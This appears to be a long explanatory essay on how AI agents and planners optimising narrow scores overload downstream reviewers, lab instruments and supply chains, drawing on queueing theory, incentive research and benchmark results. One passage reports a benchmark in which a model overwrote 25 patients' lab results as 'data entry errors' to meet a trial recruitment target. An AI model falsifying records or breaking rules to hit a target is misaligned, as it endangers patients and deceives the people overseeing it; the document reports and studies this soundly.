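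An outside count shows a similar lag. About five months into Project Glasswing, the program in which Anthropic and its partners search for flaws, the security firm VulnCheck found 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 more that maintainers had received but not confirmed as fixed. Neither set of figures shows that maintainers fixed fewer flaws than before, and the ledger omits other work they may have put off.

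Maintainers would have received many more reports if Anthropic had sent everything the model found. Of the program's 26,153 findings at the time of VulnCheck's count, only 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic says that human review is what limits how many findings it discloses. Part of the queue therefore stays with the company that runs the agent instead of reaching the maintainers. The filter is imperfect, though, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes a November drop in some totals to the many company reports that had duplicated others.

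Poor accuracy does not explain the backlog. Techzine reports that independent security firms checked 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed about 91 percent as real. A correct report may still be redundant. In June, VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, which suggests that someone else had already found the flaw. Counting those patches as results of the program would overstate what it achieved.

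The extra findings were valuable where an organization had engineers ready to act on them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148. Anthropic also reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. These firms could move staff to the new bottleneck, which a volunteer with ten hours a week can't do. A list of real flaws can still help volunteers if someone ranks it by severity, since they can then spend their limited hours on the worst ones.

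### Restricting what comes in

Open-source maintainers face the same problem with pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma et al., 2026) found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When people did get involved, they often steered the agent instead of inspecting the code. An unreviewed pull request may have been merged unread or still be waiting, so the lack of review alone doesn't show whether maintainers were checking less or letting the queue grow.

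Projects have mostly responded by setting conditions on AI use rather than banning it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their policies generally permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. These rules make the author do more work before a maintainer gets involved. Newman and colleagues cite stricter guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, which require human review of every pull request. A project with that rule can't let an agent approve the pull requests its reviewers don't have time for, so it has to find more reviewers, accept a longer queue or limit submissions. GitHub lets projects limit submissions by capping open pull requests from outsiders, which keeps the queue short but restricts careful newcomers as much as careless agents.

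The same idea could apply to academic papers. Suppose a conference's program committee, swamped with AI-assisted papers, limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The limit affects only authors who would have submitted more, so the total can keep rising as more people submit. It also applies regardless of merit, so an author with six good papers has to hold one back. The video is more selective because it takes little effort for an author who understands the paper and is much harder for one who doesn't, but someone on the committee still has to watch it.

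## AI planners and shared equipment in automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, instruments do much of the checking, and they can't clear a backlog faster by checking each sample less thoroughly. The AI that chooses the experiments affects how many the laboratory can finish, because some experiments occupy shared machines for much longer than others. It can therefore reduce output by proposing experiments that need more time on those machines, even if it proposes no more experiments than before.

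### The loop and the planner's score

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI planner uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. In a laboratory that makes new materials, the planner might pick the ingredients, temperature and reaction time for each sample. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, wash and dry the product, and pass it on for measurement. The planner then uses the measurements to update its predictions. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the aim is typically to search the possible experiments efficiently, find the conditions that give the best result, or learn to predict results from conditions.

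Most planners use Bayesian optimization, which Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe as the most widely adopted method. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. A scoring rule then ranks the experiments. One standard rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting zero when it falls short:

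expected improvement = average of max(0, result − best result so far)

Suppose the best yield so far is 60 percent. Recipe A will yield either 58 or 66 percent, with equal probability, and recipe B either 40 or 80. A has the higher average, but its expected improvement is half of 6, or 3 points, while B's is half of 20, or 10 points, so a planner that maximizes expected improvement picks B. It would pick B even if A took half an hour and B took two days, because the formula doesn't include time. A planner that scores experiments by the information they provide also ignores time, unless its designers add a penalty for machine time.

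Researchers also usually compare planners by counting experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 benchmarks from 42 studies. A common measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the planner needs. The reference is most often random choice. If random choice takes 60 experiments and the planner takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6, however long each experiment lasts. The median acceleration factor in the review was also 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

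### A platform for making porous crystals

*Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes a robotic platform at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The platform makes metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals built from metals and organic molecules. Each sample is held in a glass vial, which a robotic arm moves between stations.

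| Step | Equipment | Time | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Heating blocks | 30 to 2,880 minutes, set by the planner | 8 blocks of 4 places |
| Each wash: spinning | Centrifuge | 60 minutes | 6 vials |
| Each wash: mixing with sound waves | Sonicator | 20 minutes | 4 vials |
| Each wash: resting in fresh solvent | Rack | 1,440 minutes | Dozens of vials |
| Drying | The same heating blocks | 1,440 minutes | 8 blocks of 4 places |
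| Measurement | Instruments off the platform | About a day | Batches of up to 16 |

The day for measurement is what the researchers expect when everything works well, and they have not reported a measured figure.

Reaction and drying both use the heating blocks, but a block can't do both at once. Each block has four places, all at the same temperature. Reactions that share a block must also end together, because the vials are under pressure and the whole block has to cool before the arm can safely remove any of them.

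McDannald and colleagues treat the timing as a job-shop problem, a standard factory scheduling problem. They divide the work on each sample into tasks and assign each task a machine and a duration. A solver looks for start times that obey all the rules and finish the whole set of samples as early as possible. For 16 samples with three washes each, it found a schedule in about 28 seconds. When the researchers added eight more samples 4.6 days into that schedule, the solver took 1.4 seconds to fit them in with the unfinished work.

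The second schedule shows a drawback of minimizing total time. Eight of the earlier samples still needed drying, and they could be dried at any time in a window of about three and a half days without delaying the end of the schedule. The solver therefore rated early and late drying equally, although the researchers wanted those samples measured as soon as possible. They solved this with separate control software that starts each task once the sample and the machine are ready.

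Two larger problems remain. The scheduler treats all samples as equally valuable, even when the planner has ranked them. The planner has no access to the schedule, so it can't account for the delay that a long reaction causes to other experiments. McDannald and colleagues considered running the scheduler for every candidate experiment, but at 28 seconds per schedule, filling a 16-place batch one place at a time with 1,000 candidates for each place would take more than five days. A rough estimate of each candidate's machine time would be much faster to compute.

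### How a planner could cut output by a third

McDannald and colleagues do not report how many samples the platform finishes per day, but the capacities they give set an upper bound. The 32 heating places provide 32 × 1,440 = 46,080 minutes of heating a day. Each sample needs its reaction time plus 1,440 minutes for drying, so:

samples per day from the heating blocks = 46,080 / (reaction minutes + 1,440)

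| Reaction time | Heating blocks, samples per day | Measurement, samples per day | Most the laboratory can finish per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 31.3 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 hours | 21.3 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 hours | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 36 hours | 12.8 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 48 hours | 10.7 | 16 | 10.7 |

The calculation ignores loading, heating and cooling times, and assumes that reactions can always share a block. It also assumes that the instruments measure one batch of 16 a day. With three washes, each sample needs four one-hour spins, including one before drying, so the centrifuge can handle 36 samples a day and is not the limit here.

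Suppose the planner has been choosing 24-hour reactions, finds that longer ones tend to give better crystals, and switches to 48-hour reactions. Its expected improvement per experiment rises, but the heating blocks become the bottleneck and output falls by a third, from 16 samples a day to 10.7. The planner's score does not reflect the lost output. The people running the laboratory would see full heating blocks and measuring instruments idle a third of the time.

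The choice of temperatures can reduce capacity even more. If every reaction needs a different temperature, each one has a block to itself and leaves three places empty. Samples can still dry four to a block, so each sample uses a whole block for its reaction time plus 360 minutes, a quarter of the drying time. The eight blocks provide 11,520 minutes a day, enough for only 6.4 samples with 24-hour reactions. Even with 6-hour reactions, the blocks would have no spare capacity. A planner may well spread its temperatures widely at the start of a search, when it has the least data. It could avoid most of the loss by choosing a few temperatures and running four samples at each, as in the researchers' example of 16 samples at four temperatures.

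The rack may limit throughput more than the heating blocks do. A sample with a 24-hour reaction and three washes, each followed by a day of rest, spends about 5.2 days on the platform. By Little's law, finishing 16 samples a day would require about 83 vials on the platform at once, or about 50 with a single wash.

### When fewer samples are better

A laboratory that finishes 10.7 samples a day may still learn faster than one that finishes 16. The better measure is how much it learns per day:

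knowledge per day = samples per day × average value of a sample

If a sample with a 24-hour reaction is worth 1 unit, the laboratory gains 16 units a day. With 48-hour reactions it needs 1.5 units per sample to do as well. At 1.2 units per sample, the planner's score is 20 percent higher but the laboratory gains only 12.8 units a day. At 2 units it gains 21.3, and the planner was right to choose the longer reactions. (Adding up values in this way assumes that the samples don't repeat each other's lessons.)

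Longer reactions don't reduce the laboratory's throughput until they average more than 24 hours, because measurement is the bottleneck up to that point. A planner that always divided its score by reaction time would favor short reactions even when the laboratory couldn't use the heating time saved. Once heating is the bottleneck, the planner should divide its score by the total time in the heating blocks, including drying. A 48-hour reaction occupies the blocks for 1.5 times as long as a 24-hour one, not twice as long.

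Simulations by Torresi and Friederich give another reason to be cautious about penalizing planners for time. Their planner can divide each step's score by its cost, but it generally found better solutions when all steps had the same cost. They explain that with equal costs, the planner puts information and the chance of an excellent result ahead of short-term savings. However, their simulated experiments never compete for a machine, so the finding doesn't show that a planner can safely ignore queues.

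McDannald and colleagues also ask whether to start 8, 16 or 24 experiments at once. Starting more produces data faster, but the planner has to choose them with less knowledge. With a 24-hour reaction, one wash and a day for measurement, each result arrives about 4.1 days after the experiment starts. A laboratory that finishes 16 samples a day therefore has about 66 under way, and the planner must choose the next ones without their results. Adesiji and colleagues found that a planner's advantage over random choice peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for four variables. A fully loaded laboratory would already have started most or all of those experiments by the time the first results arrived. Keeping every machine busy can therefore waste much of the benefit of having a planner.

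A planner that starts too few experiments at a time can also take longer than random choice, even if it needs fewer experiments. Suppose random choice needs 60 experiments to reach a target, and the planner needs 10 but must see each result before choosing the next experiment. The planner's 10 experiments, run one after another, take 41 days. The laboratory could run the 60 random experiments in four overlapping batches and finish in about a week, because none of them depends on an earlier result.

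Planners often choose several experiments at a time. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of these methods, describes how one slow experiment can leave the other machines idle if the planner waits for the whole batch to finish. Asynchronous planners avoid this delay by choosing new experiments while others are still running, and materials laboratories are beginning to use them. Some planners also account for the cost of each experiment, which the review notes makes planning part of the laboratory's scheduling.

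### When measurement is the bottleneck

*Predictive Synthesis of MOFs and COFs* (2026), a review, reports that for many porous crystals, laboratories can run more syntheses in parallel than they can analyze. *Random Combinatorial Libraries and Automated Nanoindentation for High-Throughput Structural Materials Discovery* (2025) makes a similar point about structural materials and presents a faster way to measure them. In such laboratories, a planner that speeds up synthesis mostly adds to the samples waiting for measurement.

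One remedy is to replace some slow measurements with predictions from quick ones. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026), an agent decides sample by sample, accepting the prediction when its uncertainty is low and requesting the slow measurement when it is high. For 3D-printed metal, a quick hardness test could often stand in for a test of tensile strength. But the hardness test won't detect hidden pores, so if pores weaken the metal, the predicted strength would be wrong.

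Hur and Lee are still building this laboratory and have no results yet. The only speed figure they give comes from earlier research, in which AI worked out the makeup of a material from its X-ray pattern about 100 times faster than the standard method. The instrument still has to record the pattern before AI can analyze it. If recording and analysis each took half an hour, making analysis 100 times faster would cut the total time by only about half.

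At the NIST platform, the benefit of predictions would also depend on the heating blocks. If half the samples could skip the slow measurement, measurement capacity would double from 16 to 32 samples a day. The laboratory could then finish 21.3 samples a day with 12-hour reactions, a gain of a third, but it would gain nothing with 24-hour reactions because the heating blocks can't supply more than 16 samples a day.

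Torresi and Friederich tested a related method in simulated searches through existing data on molecules. After a low-cost first measurement, their planner decides whether to continue with that sample, return to an earlier one or start a new one. The first measurement cost about a tenth as much as the second in two tests, a fiftieth in another and almost nothing in the fourth. In three of the four tests, the planner found a molecule in the top 1 percent with half the budget that standard Bayesian optimization needed. The simulation can store any number of half-finished samples at no cost, but a real laboratory would need storage space and a limit on how many it keeps.

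An agent can also decide which finished samples to measure. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controlled an instrument for separating and identifying chemicals during a search for the best way to make a dye. The experiment used one plate of 28 samples. When the researchers replayed the data with a limit on measurements, the agent reached the best sample at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. It identified the best sample in every replay that allowed at least eight measurements. At eight per plate, the instrument could serve three plates with 24 measurements, fewer than the 28 needed to measure every sample on one plate. In the live experiment, however, the operator told the agent to measure all 28 samples, so it could not save instrument time by skipping some.

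### Instrument queues and long waits

There is little published evidence that planners cause these losses in working laboratories. McDannald and colleagues present calculated schedules rather than a measured loss. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for coordinating agents with laboratory equipment, but their argument is mainly about design. They propose that agents describe experiments in a standard form so that software can check them and schedule them across all the instruments.

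Yang and colleagues write that a human scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments a week, while an agent can easily propose hundreds an hour. If an agent proposed 100 an hour around the clock, a laboratory that finishes 16 samples a day would test fewer than 1 percent of them. Untested ideas do little harm until an agent submits them as jobs to shared instruments. Before then, the planner can drop any that new results make pointless. Yang and colleagues report that experiments in shared automated laboratories often wait in queues. Because the software treats each job as a fixed sequence of steps, it can't combine similar jobs or move an important one forward.

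Many procedures also include fixed waits that are longer than necessary. The manual for one incubator recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature. Software with better sensor data could start the next step as soon as conditions were stable. Shortening the wait would increase the laboratory's output only if the incubator, or something waiting for it, were limiting that output.

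The order of experiments also affects how long they take. Yang and colleagues cite instruments that can take 12 hours to cool between tests at different temperatures. Suppose heating takes almost no time and an agent requests ten one-hour tests at a low temperature and ten at a high one. Running all the cold tests first takes 20 hours. Alternating cold and hot tests requires nine cooling periods and takes 128 hours. An agent that picks the most informative test each time could easily end up alternating. The scheduler at NIST avoids this problem by running the lower temperature first when two tasks use the same block at different temperatures.

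Yang and colleagues tested their system in an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan, where it measured how well six salt solutions conduct electricity. The laboratory's earlier software always measured density and viscosity as well, but the new system skipped those steps. The researchers say this saved time and materials but do not report how much.

*A multi-robot–multi-task scheduling system for autonomous chemistry laboratories* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on scheduling. It describes a system that coordinates three robots and 18 stations. The system completed four chemical experiments in nearly 40 percent less time than running them one after another, even though steps within each experiment already overlapped. In a worked example with three tasks, total time fell from 84 to 38 minutes. These results show that coordination can save time,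 but not that a planner had caused the delay. A laboratory that already overlaps its experiments would gain less.

Faster work at a single station is easier to demonstrate than a gain for the whole laboratory. *Optimization of Robotic Liquid Handling as a Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2025) reports that three minutes of planning saved 61 minutes of liquid handling in a search for new materials. Whether the search finished sooner depends on whether liquid handling was the bottleneck. On the NIST platform, dispensing the ingredients takes about a minute per sample in a process that lasts days, so faster dispensing would make almost no difference to the total time.

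The planner itself can be the bottleneck. In *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope* (2026), researchers timed each step as a planner tuned a microscope. The planner's calculations took up most of the time per step, both with four settings to tune and with seven. A simpler planner that chose slightly worse settings might have finished sooner.

### What laboratories should report

In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) recommend that laboratories report two throughput figures, both covering preparation and measurement. Theoretical throughput is the system's maximum rate, and demonstrated throughput is the rate it achieved in the experiments. One of their own systems could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour but took about 100 with the longer reactions they studied, so reporting only the theoretical figure would overstate its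 output about twelvefold.

They also recommend reporting how long a system can run with and without human help. One of their systems could run for a month, but someone had to supply a fresh ingredient every two days. If an operator planned for the full month but forgot the ingredient, the laboratory would stall by the third day.

Volk and Abolhasani find that more data often can't make up for noisy data, so precision should be considered alongside throughput. Suppose a new method measures three times as many samples an hour but doubles the random error. The laboratory would have to average four repeats to restore the original precision, so it would get only three-quarters as many equally reliable results an hour as before.

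Demonstrated throughput doesn't show whether a planner made good use of the machines, since a laboratory can raise it by running short, uninformative experiments. The time needed to reach a stated goal is harder to improve this way, because it depends on both how many experiments the laboratory runs and how useful they are. Hur and Lee plan to measure this time in their laboratory.

Successes also need to be counted carefully. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, made 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, according to the amended account cited in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). That is about 2.1 compounds a day, but counting every target would give 3.4. The paper recommends separate totals for attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed materials, with independent measurements where X-ray patterns are ambiguous. A planner that proposed many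 hard-to-identify materials could raise the first two totals while adding work for the instruments needed to confirm the materials.

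## Why an agent scored on one stage ignores the cost to others

A laboratory planner can keep choosing longer reactions while its score rises, because the score leaves out machine time. A coding agent may keep sending changes to overloaded reviewers because its score leaves out their time. It may also do so because it has no information about the review queue, or because it has the information but lacks permission to stop. Changes pile up in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

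| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score omits the cost | The operator counts changes submitted | Change the score |
| The agent has no view of the cost | The review queue is in a system it can't read | Show it the queue |
| The agent has no authority to act | Its instructions are to complete every task it receives | Let it pause, or give it someone to ask |

Changing only the agent's score or only what it can see may achieve nothing. An agent that earns a point for every change still gains by submitting more, even if an operator shows it the queue. The planner on the NIST platform would need both a new score and a view of the schedule.

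### What one more change costs

Suppose that each finished change is worth v, and that each change costs c for every day it spends in review, because users are waiting for it or someone has to keep it up to date. Reviewers can handle m changes a day, and agents submit a. In the simple queue, a change spends an average of 1/(m − a) days in review, so there are a/(m − a) changes in review at a time, and

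net value per day = v × a − c × a/(m − a)

If the agents submit slightly more, each additional change adds v in finished work and c × m/(m − a)² in waiting costs. Net value is highest when these are equal, which gives

best a = m − √(c × m/v)

With m = 10, v = 10 and c = 1, the best rate is 9 changes a day.

| Changes per day | Value of finished work | Cost of waiting | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
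| 8 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 9 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 9.5 | 95 | 19 | 76 |
| 9.8 | 98 | 49 | 49 |
| 9.9 | 99 | 99 | 0 |

When an agent that earns a point per change goes from 9 changes a day to 9.9, its score rises by 10 percent, but the net value falls from 81 to zero. End-to-end throughput also rises by 10 percent, so an operator who watched only throughput would miss the loss too.

Most of the cost of an extra change falls on other changes. At 9 a day, a change spends an average of one day in review, which costs 1. But adding a change raises total waiting costs by 10, because other changes have to wait longer. If many agents each decide whether to submit one change, it is therefore not enough to deduct that change's own waiting time from its author's score. Submitting would still pay as long as the expected time in review was under 10 days, and it reaches 10 days at 9.9 changes a day, exactly where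 the net value is zero. A charge of 9 per change would stop the agents at 9 a day. (A single agent that wrote all the changes, and lost a point for every day that any of them waited, would stop there without a charge.)

*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) studies the same conflict among customers who can see the length of a queue before they join it. Each customer compares the reward for being served with the cost of the expected wait. With the numbers above, a change submitted when 20 others are in review has an expected review time of 2.1 days, so submitting it is worthwhile. Submitting remains worthwhile until there are 100 changes in review.

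That limit of 100 stays the same however fast the agents write, which Naor takes as a sign that it can't be best for the group. The best limit depends on the rate, and by Naor's formula it is 13 changes in review if agents write 10 a day and 6 if they write 16. At 16 a day, a limit of 6 gives a net value of about 93 a day. If the agents instead follow their own interests, the queue stays close to 100 and the net value is about 2. Showing an agent the queue therefore helps little if its score leaves out the delay to others.

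The limit of 6 also does better than the best fixed rate, which was worth 81, because it lets in more work when the reviewers are free and less when they are busy. Turning a change away costs nothing in Naor's model, but a coding agent has already spent money on a change by the time it submits it. An operator would therefore do better to apply the limit before the agent starts writing.

A toll of between 9.3 and 9.4 per change would have the same effect as the limit of 6. Naor adds that a toll collector who wants to maximize revenue will set the toll too high, so a review team that treated the charges as its own score could turn away useful work. But Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the most profitable toll is also the best one for everyone if all customers value their time equally and the operator can charge a two-part tariff.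 Naor's basic result also holds for less random or more random arrivals, as *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* shows.

### Rewarding one task and hoping for another

Managers had trouble with narrow scores long before they had AI agents. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that judged its claims staff by returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but often kept quiet when it paid too much. Staff could have written to ask for clarification, but that would have hurt another measure, the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The department looked fast and accurate by its own measures, which often missed overpayments.

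Kerr blames such systems partly on managers who like simple numbers and focus on the most visible parts of a job. Both causes apply to agents, since submitted changes are easier to count than the time a reviewer loses to interruptions. Kerr also suspects that some managers are getting the behavior they want, whatever they say. At the company that told engineers to double their merged pull requests, a manager responsible for that number had little reason to object to silent approvals. Because the article is a collection of cases, it doesn't show how often rewards encourage the wrong behavior.

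*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a strong reward for one task can lead a worker to neglect others. In its model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the employer pays for one of these, an hour spent on any other task earns less for the same effort, so the worker stops doing the other tasks.

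Suppose a contractor will work 8 hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is split. The value of the work is the hours spent writing code multiplied by the hours spent testing it, so both are essential. At the employer's request, the contractor does 4 hours of each, which gives a value of 16. The employer then adds a bonus for each piece of code written but can't measure testing. The contractor now works 10 hours, all on writing code, and the value falls to zero.

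Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. The result depends on the assumptions that the unmeasured task is essential and that people will do some work without a bonus.

They also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. An operator could follow this advice by having one agent write code and another test it, and scoring only the first. Testing would no longer suffer, but the queue for human review could still grow, because reviewing the coding agent's extra changes takes up the reviewers' time and none of the agent's.

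The theory applies to AI agents only in part:

- An agent doesn't get tired. But if its operator limits how much computing it can use on a job, whatever it spends on writing more changes is unavailable for testing them. The conflict weakens as computing gets cheaper, although the reviewers' time remains just as scarce.
- Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that actions with high scores become more likely, gives the score a role much like pay. But this happens during training. If the operator changes the score afterward, the agent will go on as before until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.
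- A prompted agent receives no pay, and a target in its prompt works as an instruction. Without a target, it resembles the contractor on a fixed wage, who is willing to divide the time as the employer prefers. Developers can't count on this in an agent that they have trained only on the measured task.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested how far prompted agents will go to meet a target. They gave 12 models 40 simulated jobs in which the target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model described the other 25 patients' laboratory results as data entry errors and overwrote them. The recruitment stage could then meet its target, but the trial would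 receive 25 patients who did not qualify.

The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues worded each job in two ways. Averaged over the models, violations were almost as common when the prompt only mentioned the target (about 29 percent of runs) as when it demanded the result (about 33 percent). The benchmark has no version without a target, so it doesn't show how many violations the targets caused. It also measures rule-breaking rather than the output of later stages, so it wouldn't count an agent that floods reviewers with honest work. Several of the models now have successors.

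### Scoring an agent by the difference it makes

One repair is to give an agent credit only for what it adds to the whole. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed this in 1999 as the difference reward:

difference reward = total result − total result without this agent's action

Suppose nine agents each submit one change a day to the reviewers in the congestion example. The net value is 81. Without one agent it would be 76, so each agent's difference reward is 5, although its change is worth 10. If a tenth agent then submits 0.9 changes a day, the net value falls to zero and the tenth agent's difference reward is −81. If agents were scored on the number of changes they submit, the tenth would get almost as much credit as each of the others.

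An agent's difference reward is the total result minus the result without that agent. The agent's actions don't affect the result without it, so any action that raises its difference reward raises the total by the same amount. An operator could also score every agent on the total itself. But in a large group, the total mostly reflects what the other agents did, so an agent can take a long time to learn which of its own actions helped.

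Wolpert and Tumer tested this in a simulation where each agent chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar that is less enjoyable when crowded. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents scored on the total took 1,250 weeks to reach the best result when only one night had any value, and 6,500 weeks when all nights were equally good. Agents given a difference reward took about a fifth as long in the first case and less than a thirtieth as long in the second. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that each agent needed to know only the attendance on the night it chose. In a review queue, an agent could likewise estimate the delay it causes from a few figures about the queue.

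Difference rewards have also worked on physical machines. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) used them to train microscopic robots to move an object together. Hand-designed individual rewards led to a biased strategy and worse performance.

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. Tumer and Agogino ran an air traffic simulator one extra time for each agent to find out, according to *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026). A software team can't rerun a past day without one of its changes. It could estimate the result with a queueing formula or a trained model, but the agent would then learn from any errors in the estimate.

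Researchers often save effort by comparing the two cases over a short period. The wildfire benchmark replays a single step of the fire without one agent's help, and the microrobot experiment covers only the time a single action takes. This works for effects that appear at once, but a change that joins a queue of 50 does no visible harm in the next hour and still delays the changes behind it until the queue empties. Repeating the short comparison every hour doesn't solve this, because the change is already in the queue when later comparisons start, so its harm appears in both cases and cancels out.

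Difference rewards give agents a reason to hold back only if the team's total counts delays against it. Suppose 16 agents each submit one change a day, the reviewers can handle 10 a day, and the total is the number of finished changes. If any one agent stopped, the team would still finish 10, so each agent's difference reward, the amount it adds to the total, is zero whether it submits or not.

Removing an agent can also create an artificial situation. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes agents that report on separate regions of a medical image and another agent that combines their reports. The researchers tried difference rewards instead of a shared score, but leaving out one regional report gave the combining agent unfamiliar, incomplete input, so the reward partly measured how well it coped with that input. Human reviewers might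 similarly read more carefully if they knew the testing agent was switched off, which would make that agent look less useful than it was.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) requires that when an agent is removed to measure its contribution, the comparison must not depend on what that agent produced in the same run. The paper trains one agent to think about a problem and another to solve it, and measures the thinker's contribution by having the solver try the problem alone. If the solver had already read the thinker's notes, its solo attempt would still benefit from them, and the thinker would get too little credit.

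### Scoring the queues on both sides

Traffic engineers have a simpler repair that requires no replay. A traffic signal that earns a point for every car it lets through can jam the next junction. Pressure-based control takes the road ahead into account:

pressure = cars queuing on the way in − cars queuing on the way out

The signal calculates the pressure for each set of movements that can have a green light together. If 20 cars are waiting to go north and 18 are already queuing on the road ahead, the pressure is 20 − 18 = 2. If 8 cars are waiting to go east onto an empty road, the pressure is 8. The signal gives the eastbound cars the green light, although more cars could get through this intersection if the northbound cars went.

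For a coding agent, the pressure would be the number of tasks waiting to be written minus the number of changes waiting for review. If 12 tasks and 5 changes are waiting, the pressure is 7 and the agent keeps working. If 15 changes are waiting instead, the pressure is −3 and the agent stops. The operator has to give the agent access to the review queue to calculate the pressure, so the method also gives the agent information it was missing.

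The writing agent's score covers only the next queue downstream, so a backlog of reviewed changes waiting for release affects it only if the reviewers slow down too, as they would under back-pressure.

Pressure also doesn't measure how many cars are waiting. It is the same when 20 cars are heading for a road with a queue of 20 as when both roads are empty. In *Biased Pressure*, Ibrokhimov, Kim and Kang (2022) therefore add the number of incoming cars to the score. They used reinforcement learning to train signals to set the length of each green light, and tested them in a simulator. Compared with ordinary pressure, the new score cut the average journey time by 10 to 15 seconds in a network of 9 junctions and by 60 to 70 seconds in one of 32.

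Ibrokhimov and colleagues also compared their signals with fixed timings and three other adaptive methods. In the larger network, journeys were 47.7 seconds shorter on average, and in one test with heavy traffic 478 more vehicles an hour got through. The researchers counted vehicles that had left the whole network, so these results are end-to-end. They reported this count alongside travel time because a badly run network can fill up and keep new cars out, which travel time alone would miss. But two of the rival methods also used pressure, so the experiment doesn't show how much a signal gains by considering the next road. The improvement over ordinary pressure came from giving more weight to the junction's own queue, which suggests that a score can also give local work too little weight.

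The experiment also shows that limiting a system's authority can worsen its results. Pedestrians need the lights to change in a fixed order and stay green long enough for them to cross, so a signal may have to serve a nearly empty road while cars wait on a full one. The signals did better in all four simulated traffic patterns, especially in heavy traffic, when they could choose any order, but the researchers kept the fixed order for safety. An operator may have equally good reasons not to let a coding agent pause customers' requests, but the agent then needs a quick way to reach someone who can.

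### Language-model agents in supply chains

Much of the experimental evidence on language-model agents working in a series of stages comes from the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Orders and deliveries take time, and players pay for unsold stock and late deliveries. Small changes in customer demand typically grow into large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. A retailer that orders in bursts causes trouble for its suppliers upstream, whereas a coding agent causes trouble for the reviewers downstream.

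Players in the classic game can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers want. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) identifies this unequal information as the game's core constraint, but sharing more information doesn't always help. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave every agent the current customer demand, and the chain's total cost fell by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. When they added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it, costs fell by 69 percent for an older model, GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Adding data on stock levels and deliveries in transit often made the swings in orders larger.

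Long and colleagues also compared two ways of training agents. They trained a separate copy of the model Qwen-3 4B for each company, using only that company's costs. The resulting chain did worse than one with untrained agents. They then trained a single shared model on the experience of all four companies. The average cost of the chain fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst of 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353.

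The experiment shows that training each stage in isolation can backfire, but it can't show that the local score was the reason, because the shared model that performed best also learned from each company's own costs. Unlike the separate models, it learned from all four positions in the chain, which may have taught it to order in a way that suited its neighbors. It also had four companies' experience to learn from instead of one.

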